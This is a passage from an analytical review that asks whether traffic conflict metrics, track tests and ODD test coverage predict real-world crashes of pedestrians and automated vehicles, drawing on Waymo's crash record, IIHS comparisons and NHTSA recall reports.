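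The usual extreme-value calculation gave a high crash risk for most signal cycles in Dhaka. The paper therefore subtracts a local baseline and sets any negative result to zero:

$$\text{adjusted risk} = \text{risk} - \left(\text{average risk} + z \times \text{standard deviation}\right).$$

The adjustment is reasonable because people in Dhaka routinely cross through gaps that would be alarming elsewhere, but the result is very sensitive to $z$, which the analyst chooses. Suppose the average risk is 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and one signal cycle has a risk of 0.60. The adjusted risk is about 0.036 with $z = 1.645$ but 0.004, about a ninth as much, with $z = 1.96$. Agreement with past crashes is therefore weak evidence of absolute validity unless the analyst fixes $z$ before looking at them.

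As in Leeds, agreement is also easier to reach because there were few crashes. The nine Dhaka junctions had 36 recorded crashes, an average of four each. For a junction with four crashes, the 95% interval for the expected number runs from 1.1 to 10.2.

These studies give more reason to think that pedestrian crashes can be predicted, but they don't show whether conflicts add anything to a count of encounters, which is Johnsson's main doubt. For cyclists, the study of the nine Scandinavian junctions is still the most direct test described here.

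### Emergency braking on the track and on the road

Automatic emergency braking allows a different kind of check, which is whether test results predict crashes. The system brakes the car when it detects an imminent collision, and Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for car safety, tests it with pedestrian dummies. If good test results led directly to safety on the road, crashes with pedestrians should have fallen sharply among cars that do well in the tests.

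*From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios* (Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues) cites 13 publications to support the finding that driver assistance has had a limited effect on crashes with vulnerable road users. It also cites tests in which performance dropped under more realistic conditions, such as other people and objects nearby, different clothing, or changes in light and weather.

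The crash data may explain this. In the most common type of pedestrian crash, the car and the pedestrian are both going straight and their paths cross. This type makes up 52% of pedestrian crashes in Germany, after weighting to match police records. In the German sample of such crashes, 72% happened in daylight, and in 55% nothing blocked the view.

Suppose a system prevents 90% of crashes in which a pedestrian crosses straight ahead, in daylight and in full view, but no others. If light and visibility are independent, crashes of this type make up 0.52 × 0.72 × 0.55, or about 21%, of all pedestrian crashes, and the system prevents about 19% of the total. This is not an estimate of the true effect, because real systems also work in some other situations and Euro NCAP has added many scenarios since 2014. But it shows that a system with a 90% success rate on the track can prevent a much smaller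 share of crashes on the road, even if it works exactly as tested.

Deaths tend to occur in conditions further from the ideal. In a Swedish sample of 79 fatal crashes of this type, 57% happened at night, dusk or dawn. A crash count can also understate the benefit, because it still includes crashes in which the car slowed down before hitting someone.

Petersson and colleagues also examined the last seconds before 471 reconstructed German crashes. The cars' strongest braking averaged 1.4 m/s² when the pedestrian came from the right and 1.8 m/s² when the pedestrian came from the left, far below the 6 m/s² or more of an emergency stop. Many drivers must have braked barely or not at all. An automatic brake could help most in these crashes. In Güttinger's second model, a count of near misses may not reflect them.

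Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol begins to vary the conditions of its existing tests, for example by adding street furniture or other road users near the dummy. At first, each test changes only one condition. Making a system more sensitive in cluttered streets may also make it brake for pedestrians who were never going to step into the road.

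## Does covering the operational design domain in tests predict safety on the road?

Covering more of the operational design domain (ODD) in tests leads to fewer crashes only if the tests find more faults, the developer fixes them, and they are the kind that cause crashes on real roads. If the developer of a driverless taxi reports that its tests cover 95% of the ODD, that figure does not by itself show that the tests found most of the faults or that the taxi will seldom crash in service.

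### Coverage and faults in simulation

Researchers can plant known faults in driving software and count how many a set of tests reveals. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (Hawkins and Alexander, 2019) did this with a simple simulated car that had to find a target on a road map without hitting other cars. It classified the maps by three distances, such as the distance from the start to the target, with six levels each, which gave 216 combinations, or cells. One method of choosing tests generated 20,000 maps and ran only those that filled an empty cell. The other ran random maps for the same computing time. Both ran each map seven times, with a different fault each time.

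| Average of five repetitions | Guided by coverage | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Maps run | about 170 | 218 |
| Cells covered | about 80% | 36% |
| Planted faults found | 7 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Faults revealed per map | 5.05 | 4.50 |
| Maps that revealed all seven | 27% | 20% |

Doubling the coverage made little difference. The random maps revealed faults more often in total (about 980 times, compared with 860) because they were quicker to run, so more of them were run. In another experiment, where coverage ranged from 38% to 68%, it explained only 17% of the variation in the share of runs that revealed a fault.

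These experiments could hardly have shown a large benefit, because the seven faults were easy to find and the car had an accident in about a third of runs even without them. The share of runs that reveal a fault is also a poor measure, because it can stay the same while new tests find new kinds of fault.

Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, expected coverage to do better with subtler faults. They used a more realistic simulator and changed how the car's camera software recognises other vehicles at a junction. One fault, for example, raised the confidence the software needed to recognise a vehicle from the normal 70% to 80%. Random tests still revealed more failures. But they counted failures rather than different faults, so a random run that happened to repeat one dangerous situation many times would score well.

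*PhysCov* (Hildebrandt, von Stein and Elbaum, 2023) reports a more favourable result. Its coverage measure counts a test as new if a simplified description of the vehicle's surroundings differs from those in earlier tests. With two vehicles in two simulators, coverage had a high positive correlation with the number of crashes found.

A larger set of tests covers more of the ODD and also finds more crashes, so size alone can produce a correlation between coverage and crashes found, just as heavy traffic can produce one between conflicts and crashes at junctions. A fair comparison uses many sets with the same number of tests but different coverage.

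The usefulness of a coverage measure also depends on what it counts. In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yang, Zhou and Chen compared five tools that alter scenarios to provoke violations, using more than 500 hours of simulation. The share of map locations that a tool reached usefully supplemented the number of different violations it found, but the share of the software's code that it ran did not distinguish good tools from poor ones. *S3C Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage for Autonomous Vehicles* describes scenes by how the objects in them are arranged. In simulation, this description separated the kinds of input that cause failures better than existing techniques did.

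Hawkins and Alexander's results suggest that coverage helps when its categories affect what the vehicle has to do. The distances they used were largely unrelated to most of the planted faults, and coverage-guided maps revealed those faults only 3 to 6 percentage points more often. The difference was 16 points for two faults that appeared only during overtaking, probably because longer routes gave the car more chances to overtake.

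### The missing link to crashes in service

All these results come from simulation, and none of the studies compares coverage with crashes on the road, so it is still an assumption that a vehicle tested to 95% coverage is safer in service than one tested to 80%. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* lists the validation of scenario metrics as a research gap. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, reported no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that there are no meaningful coverage criteria to guide the choice of tests. That claim is too strong if it includes pairwise coverage, which engineers can use to choose the next test.

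The obvious study would compare fleets. Each developer would calculate coverage the same way and record it before release, and researchers would later compare it with crashes per mile under similar conditions. But there are too few driverless fleets for this to work well, and developers may all report coverage close to 100%.

A single large fleet offers more data, so researchers could divide its ODD into well-tested and poorly tested conditions and compare the crash rates. Suppose the fleet drives equally far in both and has 1.28 crashes per million miles overall, the rate in the independent study of Waymo. If the crash rate were twice as high in poorly tested conditions, about 57 million miles would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If it were only 20% higher, detecting the difference with the same probability would take about 740 million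 miles, during which the software would change many times.

Developers also tend to test most where they expect trouble. Complex junctions might therefore be both the most heavily tested places and the ones with the most crashes, which would make testing look harmful. To correct for this, the researchers would have to divide the fleet's crash rate in each condition by human drivers' crash rate in the same condition.

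### What a coverage figure leaves out

Coverage counts only the attributes that somebody has listed. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), engineers who find every critical scenario within the parameter ranges they defined still can't claim to have found them all, because others may lie outside those ranges. Hawkins and Alexander argue that writing the list is still useful in itself, because it makes analysts think of more cases and makes them less likely to repeat the developers' mistakes than if they wrote each test directly.

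A listed attribute can also be too coarse. In April 2026, Waymo's vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into motorway construction zones in Phoenix, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had improved how the vehicles responded to closures. In May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. A single "construction zone" tag would not distinguish the signs from the cones. In November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly over closed motorway lanes, as Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

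Unweighted coverage also counts a blizzard as much as a dry afternoon, while weighting by exposure gives rare dangers almost no effect on the result. In *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022), the French transport ministry's directorate for infrastructure and mobility (DGITM) uses one approach to search for rare, severe cases, even if nobody can estimate their probability, and another to estimate overall safety from how often each scenario occurs. Reporting weighted and unweighted coverage separately is better than combining them into one figure.

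Neither figure shows how well the vehicle drove. A taxi that hits a pedestrian in every test can have 100% coverage. DGITM leaves the criteria for passing a test open and states that its method doesn't demonstrate a quantified level of safety. Developers can easily address this by publishing the test results alongside the coverage, but they also have to decide how many passes are enough.

One pass per combination is enough only if the vehicle behaves consistently. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that coverage criteria assume a vehicle that completes a manoeuvre from one starting state should also complete it from any state along the way. Most of the eight open-source autopilots in the paper's tests did not behave this way. If a taxi fails at random in 10% of attempts under one combination of conditions, a single test has a 90% chance of missing the problem. To show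 with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, the developer needs 29 passes in a row. For an ODD with 1,024 combinations, that makes about 30,000 tests.

Coverage figures can also include tests that did not run as planned. Simulators based on generative AI create traffic from written requests, and one asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may produce a daytime scene without pedestrians. *WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes between the conditions an engineer requests, the conditions the simulator produces, and those that provide valid evidence once duplicates and simulator errors are excluded. In the paper's main experiment, the simulator fully carried out 304 of 360 requested runs. A developer who counted all 360 would have overstated the evidence, whether or not the runs were realistic.

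A coverage figure applies only to the software version tested. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. The software had long included a feature to avoid blocking buses, but the problem appeared only after an August 2025 release changed how it predicted other road users' behavior. After that change, the software classified some vehicles as being in the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Tests of the previous version could have covered school buses thoroughly without revealing the fault.

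### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo vehicle came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. TTNews places the event in San Antonio, Texas. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the fault affected 3,791 vehicles, which might slow down for such water on higher-speed roads but not stop.

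The same day, Waymo changed what it calls the "approved scope of operation" to exclude more situations with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The recall report doesn't reproduce the full ODD, but these situations were presumably inside it, because Waymo would not otherwise have needed to exclude them.

Coverage of single values can reach 100% without revealing the gap. Suppose the developer lists four road surfaces (dry, wet, puddles, flooded) and four speed limits (25, 30, 35 and 40 mph). Four tests can include every value once. If the flooded road has a 25 mph limit and the road with the 40 mph limit is dry, no test combines a flooded road with a 40 mph limit.

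| Coverage measure | Would it show the gap? |
|---|---|
| Single values | No, because "flooded" and "40 mph" each appear in a test |
| Pairs of values | Yes, because the pair "flooded, 40 mph" is missing |
| Pairs, with rainfall listed instead of flooding | Not reliably, because a road can stay flooded after the rain stops |
| Coverage weighted by driving time | Barely, because the missing pair might be 0.01% of driving |

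Pairwise coverage is the best fit here. Cui and colleagues include it in their measure because failures often come from an interaction between the surroundings and the vehicle's behaviour rather than from one condition alone. However, it covers flooding only if someone has listed flooding as a condition, and it may not be enough if the response also depends on a third factor, such as the traffic behind.

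Pairwise coverage would also have failed to reveal the problem if Waymo had tested this pair but accepted slowing down as a safe response. This is possible, since NHTSA's report doesn't describe the earlier tests. The vehicle had detected the water but wrongly continued. A test would have revealed that error only if passing required the vehicle to stop before the water.

### Matching human drivers to the same roads and times

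The ODD has a better-established use in comparing a fleet's crash rate with that of human drivers. Human crash rates vary with the road, area and time of day, and a robotaxi fleet drives in a different mix of these conditions than human drivers do. Analysts can correct for this difference in four steps.

1. Remove human crashes and miles from conditions in which the fleet doesn't drive.
2. Divide the rest into cells, such as city streets at night in one district.
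3. Calculate the human crash rate $h_i$ in each cell $i$.
4. Average these rates, using the fleet's share of miles in each cell, $w_i$, as weights:

$$\text{matched benchmark} = \sum_i w_i h_i.$$

The figures in this table are invented to show how the correction works.

| Cell | Human crashes per million miles | Share of human miles | Share of fleet miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 1 | 60% | 10% |
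| City street by day | 4 | 30% | 50% |
| City street at night | 6 | 10% | 40% |

In this example, human drivers have 2.4 crashes per million miles overall, but would have 4.5 if they drove where and when the fleet does. A fleet with 3 crashes per million miles has a crash rate 25% above the unmatched benchmark but 33% below the matched one. Matching only the type of road would raise the benchmark to 4.15, so the time of day matters less than the type of road.

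Step 3 requires the distance people drive in each cell, which crash records don't contain. Insurance data offer a partial solution. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Di Lillo and colleagues that compared liability claims with a human benchmark calibrated by zip code. That calibration adjusts for area but not, by itself, for time of day. Smaller cells match the fleet more closely but contain fewer crashes, so their rates are less certain.

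Another approach is to compare automated vehicles with human drivers who do similar work. Cruise, a former robotaxi company, compared its first million driverless miles in San Francisco with 5.6 million miles of human ride-hail driving there. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives the human rate as 1 crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. It argues that some of the assumptions behind this figure are not conservative, and that the benchmark makes ride-hail driving look more dangerous than it is.

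The ride-hail study's human rate of 65 crashes per million miles is 16 times the 4.06 in the independent Waymo comparison. Busier streets are unlikely to explain the whole gap. Even if the lower figure included only reported crashes and 60% of crashes went unreported, the corrected rate would be about 10. The ride-hail study probably counted many minor contacts that the Waymo comparison left out. A fleet with 20 crashes per million miles would have about 70% fewer crashes than humans by the ride-hail benchmark, but five times as many by the other. Analysts therefore have to match the definition of a crash before they match roads and hours.

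*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types in driverless and human crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. It can therefore include every company that has to report crashes to NHTSA, but it can't show whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers. If a fleet had 90% fewer crashes at junctions and 50% fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers, it would have fewer rear-end crashes, but they would make up a larger share of its total.

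A benchmark also has to change when the ODD does. Waymo excluded some roads at times of flood risk, so a fair comparison after that change should leave out human driving on those roads at those times. Suppose that driving accounts for 1% of human miles but 3% of human crashes. Including it would raise the human benchmark crash rate by about 2%, and the fleet would look slightly safer only because it had avoided those roads when they might flood.

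## Do the metrics track the safety of automated fleets?

A matched benchmark shows whether a fleet crashes more or less often than human drivers. Testing a metric takes one more step, because researchers also need the metric's value for the same fleet. Suppose they divide a fleet's driving into groups, such as cities or software versions. For each group $i$, let $h_i$ be the matched human crash rate and $m_i$ the number of conflicts per mile. A simple model is

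$$\text{expected crashes}_i = \text{miles}_i \times h_i \times k\,m_i^{\,c},$$

where $k$ is a constant. As in the model for junctions, $c$ shows what conflict counts add. If it is 1, halving the conflicts halves the crashes.

Estimating $c$ takes many miles. According to Waymo, its driverless cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, so a software version that drives 40 million miles would have about 27. If the next version had half as many conflicts and $c$ were 1, it would have about 13 over the same distance, and the difference would barely be statistically significant. Injury crashes with pedestrians happen about once per 40 million miles, which is far too rare for such a comparison.

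### Metrics measured on automated cars

Studies that calculate conflict metrics for automated cars mostly compare them with human drivers and include no crashes. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from Waymo and Lyft cars at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. The researchers calculated time to collision (TTC), post-encroachment time (PET), time advantage and the hardest braking each encounter required. The automated cars kept larger safety margins than human drivers, and the two companies' cars differed noticeably. Rahmani and colleagues warn that such caution can surprise human drivers and so create danger.

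These recordings are too short to show whether the larger margins prevent crashes. The Waymo dataset covers about 570 hours, or roughly 14,000 miles at 25 mph. At Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, the expected number of crashes over that distance is 0.02.

The data cleaning may also hide the most dramatic encounters. To remove noise, Rahmani and colleagues smoothed out changes in speed that lasted less than about 2 seconds. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² for half a second, this filter spreads the braking over a longer time and lowers its peak. Both automated and human driving would look gentler than it was, but not necessarily to the same degree.

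Other researchers use such recordings to estimate crash risk. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) applies extreme value theory to close encounters that Waymo cars recorded at six sites in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. The dataset gives no locations or dates, so the researchers couldn't match the sites to crash records and instead compared predicted with observed near misses. The table adds up the results for the six sites.

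| TTC below | Predicted near misses | Observed near misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 49.0 | 38 |
| 0.5 s | 22.4 | 15 |
| 0.2 s | 4.8 | 2 |

The model predicts too many near misses, and the relative error grows as the encounters get closer to a collision. The error in the last row could easily be chance, but forecasting crashes requires extrapolating even further in the same direction. The Miami study by Anis and colleagues also uses recordings from automated cars and adds near misses with kerbs and medians. Both models estimate the risk at a location, where most of the traffic is human, not the risk of the cars that made the recordings.

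In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both test scores and crashes for one automated system, the open-source Autoware.Universe. They tested it in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. The two results agree, but both come from the tests rather than from public roads. Showing a correlation would also require several systems with different scores.

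### A trajectory score from October 2026

A fleet's collision count treats a car that missed a cyclist by 10 centimetres like one that missed by 10 metres. *FutureRisk*, a metric that Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Trajectory Is Safer?*, published in October 2026, is meant to separate the two. It gives a recorded drive of 4 seconds a score from 0 to 1. The calculation starts with the time that the car needs to deal safely with another road user:

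$$\tau = t_r + \frac{v_{\text{close}}}{a} + \epsilon.$$

Here $t_r$ is the reaction time, $v_{\text{close}}$ the closing speed, $a$ the available deceleration and $\epsilon$ an allowance for uncertainty. With a reaction time of 1 second, a closing speed of 10 m/s, braking at 6 m/s² and an allowance of 0.2 seconds, the car needs about 2.9 seconds. A neural network adjusts the typical value to the situation, but at most doubles or halves it. Another part of the network estimates when a collision or an unusually hard evasive manoeuvre occurs. From these two estimates, and after a further learned correction, the method calculates a risk $R_j$ for each road user $j$, and combines the risks as

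$$R = 1 - \prod_j (1 - R_j).$$

Two road users with risks of 0.3 and 0.5 give a score of 0.65. Each additional road user nearby raises the score, so comparisons are fair only between drives in the same traffic.

Luo and colleagues tested how well the score separates drives with and without a collision in the simulated DeepAccident dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it reached 0.79. The best version of TTC reached 0.69, PET 0.67 and responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) 0.53. But the score uses the whole 4 seconds, including any collision, so the test shows only that the metric can recognise many simulated collisions afterwards. It does not show whether the metric can forecast them.

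One of their experiments bears on whether near misses and collisions are related. When the researchers left out the separate training on critical events, the result for collisions rose slightly, from 0.79 to 0.82, but the metric's correlation with how hard road users braked or swerved in collision-free drives fell from 0.28 to 0.08. In this dataset, training the metric on near misses made it better at grading them but no better at recognising collisions.

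Luo and colleagues also scored four planning programs in up to 15 simulated clips. The average score and the collision rate both rank TCP safest and AD-MLP second, but they rank UniAD and VAD in opposite orders. The paper attributes the gap between UniAD's average of 0.382 and VAD's 0.423 almost entirely to one clip. The printed scores contradict this, because the two programs scored nearly the same in that clip (0.962 and 0.975), and leaving it out for both keeps the gap at about 0.04.

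The ranking is also odd because AD-MLP, which has no camera and uses only data about the car's own motion, is safer by both measures than two programs with cameras all around the car. Nobody would expect that order on a real street, so agreement between a metric and the collision rate in these clips is poor evidence that the metric tracks the safety of a fleet.

### The crash record of driverless cars

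The largest published record of driverless crashes is Waymo's, updated on 24 September 2026. It covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas, up to the end of June. The table compares the number of injury crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected if average human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

| Injury crashes | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
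|---|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63–92% |
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90–100% |
| All types, including others | 1,023 | 182 | 82% | 79–85% |

The totals in the last row are calculated from the published rates, and the intervals from the Waymo counts. The intervals treat the human figures as exact, so they account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. An earlier peer-reviewed analysis by Kusano and colleagues, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, with an interval of 87 to 99%.

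The benchmark depends on Waymo's estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to 2.56 per million miles, and the overall reduction from 82% to 74%. The benchmark accounts for where the cars drive, but not for the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, carried out the independent study of Waymo's crash rate. Its researchers read the crash reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The interval for this reduction, which accounts only for chance, is roughly 60 to 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to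 Waymo's own figure.

The two sources differ more at the city level. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. Both figures can be right, since IIHS included crashes that only damaged property and its data end in 2024. But a metric that predicted one figure well would predict the other poorly, so researchers validating a metric have to choose the outcome before they look at the results.

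IIHS also criticises the federal reporting system as inadequate for monitoring a large expansion. Companies have to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. So nobody can check whether the differences Rahmani and colleagues measured between Waymo and Lyft cars correspond to different crash rates.

Crashes involving driverless cars are less likely to injure someone partly because many of the cars are empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 52% of driverless cars in crashes had no passenger. In the crashes it compared for severity, somebody was hurt in 28% of those with a driverless car and 66% of those with human drivers. The driverless figure rises to 44% when only occupied cars are counted, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. This part of the gap is a benefit to people who would otherwise have been inside, but it has nothing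 to do with how well the software drives, so a conflict metric should not be expected to predict it.

Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). Their safety record therefore doesn't show how safe they would be on other roads.

### What this record can test

Validating a metric requires both values of the metric and crash outcomes, and the crash record supplies only the outcomes. Waymo's downloadable files contain miles, crashes, comparisons with human drivers and the areas where the cars drove, but no conflict counts or test scores.

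If Waymo added the average PET in each city, its correlation with the injury crash rate would have to exceed 0.88 in magnitude to be statistically significant, because there are only five cities. Even a good metric could easily fall short of that, partly because some of the crash rates are based on few crashes. The rates range from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, but Austin's is based on about 11 crashes and Atlanta's on about 7.

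Comparing the whole fleet with human drivers can't show whether a metric predicts crashes, because with only two groups, any measure that differs between them will seem to. The number of sensors on the roof, for example, would seem to predict crashes too. Waymo's cars keep larger margins and crash less, which is encouraging but doesn't show that the margins are the reason they crash less.

Comparing crash types would test the metrics more strictly. Waymo's reduction is 96% for intersection crashes and 48% for front-to-rear crashes. If conflict counts are valid for both types, conflicts between crossing vehicles should also have fallen much further than rear-end conflicts. A metric that showed the same reduction for both would fail, even if it correctly ranked Waymo as safer overall. Waymo could run this test on its existing recordings if it had comparable recordings of human drivers.

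### Who hits whom

A relation between conflicts and crashes found among human drivers may not hold for automated cars, because software changes the share of conflicts that end in a crash. It also changes which vehicle causes the crash.

According to Smart Cities Dive, IIHS found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. If human drivers had 100 crashes of each kind, Waymo's cars would have 9 and 60, about 65% fewer in total. An analyst who measured only the TTC to the vehicle ahead would be studying 9 of those 69 crashes and missing the other 60, which depend largely on the driver behind.

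*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reaches a similar result for driverless cars from several companies. In the more serious rear-end crashes, these cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them (95% interval 5 to 23). For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. Much of the data is the same as in the IIHS study, so this is not independent confirmation. The calculation also assumes that being hit from behind depends only on how much a car drives. If automated cars get hit more often because they brake abruptly, the ratio exaggerates their advantage.

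Automated cars are also more often standing still when a crash happens:

| Crash type | Automated cars stationary | Human-driven cars stationary |
|---|---|---|
| Sideswipe, same direction | 65% | 6% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Straight crossing paths | 20% | 0.4% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

A metric that describes only the automated car's own driving can miss danger from another driver. For example, a stationary car's required deceleration and stopping distance are both zero, even while a lorry is scraping along its side. Analysts therefore have to calculate the metric for the other driver too.

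Human drivers may also behave differently around automated cars. Rahmani and colleagues cite several studies in which people left shorter gaps behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones, while automated cars kept longer gaps to the vehicle ahead. Counting only the longer gaps would make traffic look safer than it is. Other researchers doubt the finding, partly because the recordings come from the automated cars' own sensors. If people do follow Waymo's cars more closely, they still have not hit those cars more often than they hit one another.

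The crashes that automated cars still have also differ in type from those of human drivers. By Waymo's figures, human drivers would have had 2.4 injury crashes at intersections for every front-to-rear one, whereas its own cars had about one at intersections for every six front-to-rear. A formula that weights crossing and rear-end conflicts by their importance in human traffic would therefore lead the developer to focus too much on crossing conflicts. Salah and colleagues conclude from their review that no single metric is valid for every type of conflict. Even a good combination of metrics would need new weights for automated fleets.

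Those weights may not hold after a software update. Suppose one version brakes for pedestrians at a TTC of 3 seconds but fails to detect 1 in 1,000 of them. The next version brakes at 2 seconds and fails to detect 1 in 10,000. If a TTC below 2.5 seconds counts as a conflict, the number of conflicts rises sharply while the danger to pedestrians probably falls. An analyst who had fitted the relation on the first version would conclude that the update had made pedestrians less safe.

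### Track tests without a conflict

Testing a car on a track doesn't require waiting for crashes, but an automated car can behave in ways the test's designers did not plan for. *Challenges for the Evaluation of Automated Driving Systems*, by Schnelle, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, describes what happened when the company put its car through tests designed for driver assistance.

In one Euro NCAP test, a child dummy comes out from behind two parked vehicles. The car is supposed to arrive at a set speed, see the dummy late and brake hard. Waymo's car detected the dummy before it disappeared behind the parked vehicles, kept track of it and slowed early. It also slowed for the parked vehicles and a nearby junction, so the emergency that the test was meant to measure never arose.

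The testers then had to create one. They added two more vehicles to block the view, put objects under the vehicles and covered the signs on the track. They also deleted part of the junction and a stop sign from the car's map. In another test, they reduced the distance at which a vehicle cut in from 7.5 to 3 metres. The car avoided contact in every run, with and without the changes.

Slowing early is a safety advantage. If a child appears 10 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the car hits the child at about 31 km/h even if it brakes at 6 m/s² with no delay. With the same braking, a car that has already slowed to 20 km/h stops in 2.6 metres. A test that forces every car to arrive at 50 km/h leaves out this benefit. The original test includes it but measures little about emergency braking, because the car never needs to brake that hard.

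Schnelle and colleagues conclude that the existing protocols need changes to work for such a car. The perfect results are also a problem for validation, because if every car avoids every collision on the track, their scores are identical and can't correlate with differences in their crash rates. Harder tests would spread the scores out, but a car tested with a junction missing from its map has less information than it would have on the road. Researchers would still have to show that cars that do better in such artificial emergencies crash less in service.

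### Leading measures and the decision to release

Developers can't wait for crashes before they decide whether to release software. After calculating how many miles would be needed to demonstrate safety, RAND proposed a framework that also uses *leading measures*. Li and colleagues quote the definition, "proxy measures of driving behaviors correlated to safety outcomes". Hard braking and close encounters are candidates, but by this definition they qualify only once someone has shown the correlation. A correlation found in human traffic doesn't establish one for an automated fleet.

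Waymo uses a set of safety methods and a safety case to decide whether a software version is ready. One method compares the software's collision avoidance with that of NIEON, a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. The crash record later serves as a check on the whole process.

The two comparisons use different human drivers. The model driver is always attentive, whereas the crash benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo explains that it can't easily calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. If the software prevents 10% more simulated collisions than the model driver, we can't work out from that how many fewer crashes it should have than average drivers. The 82% in the crash record therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the test result.

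Waymo's low crash rate makes it unlikely that its approval process as a whole is badly wrong, but it is much weaker evidence about any one measure in that process. Waymo could have released equally safe software even if one of its tests were useless, as long as the others caught the serious faults.

The forecast is even harder to test because only versions that pass go on the road, so nobody sees how often the rejected ones would have crashed. Suppose versions score between 50 and 100 on a test, and the developer releases only those above 95. Crash rates could differ greatly between scores of 50 and 100 but hardly differ between 96 and 99, and chance would hide that small difference. A weak correlation between scores and crash rates among released versions would therefore not prove that the test is useless.

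Developers can partly address this by recording a forecast before each release, such as that the new version will have 30% fewer rear-end conflicts and 20% fewer rear-end crashes than the last one. Rear-end injury crashes are best suited to testing such a forecast because they are the most common, at 88 in 271 million miles. Even so, detecting a 20% reduction with 80% probability would take about 1.1 billion miles with each version.
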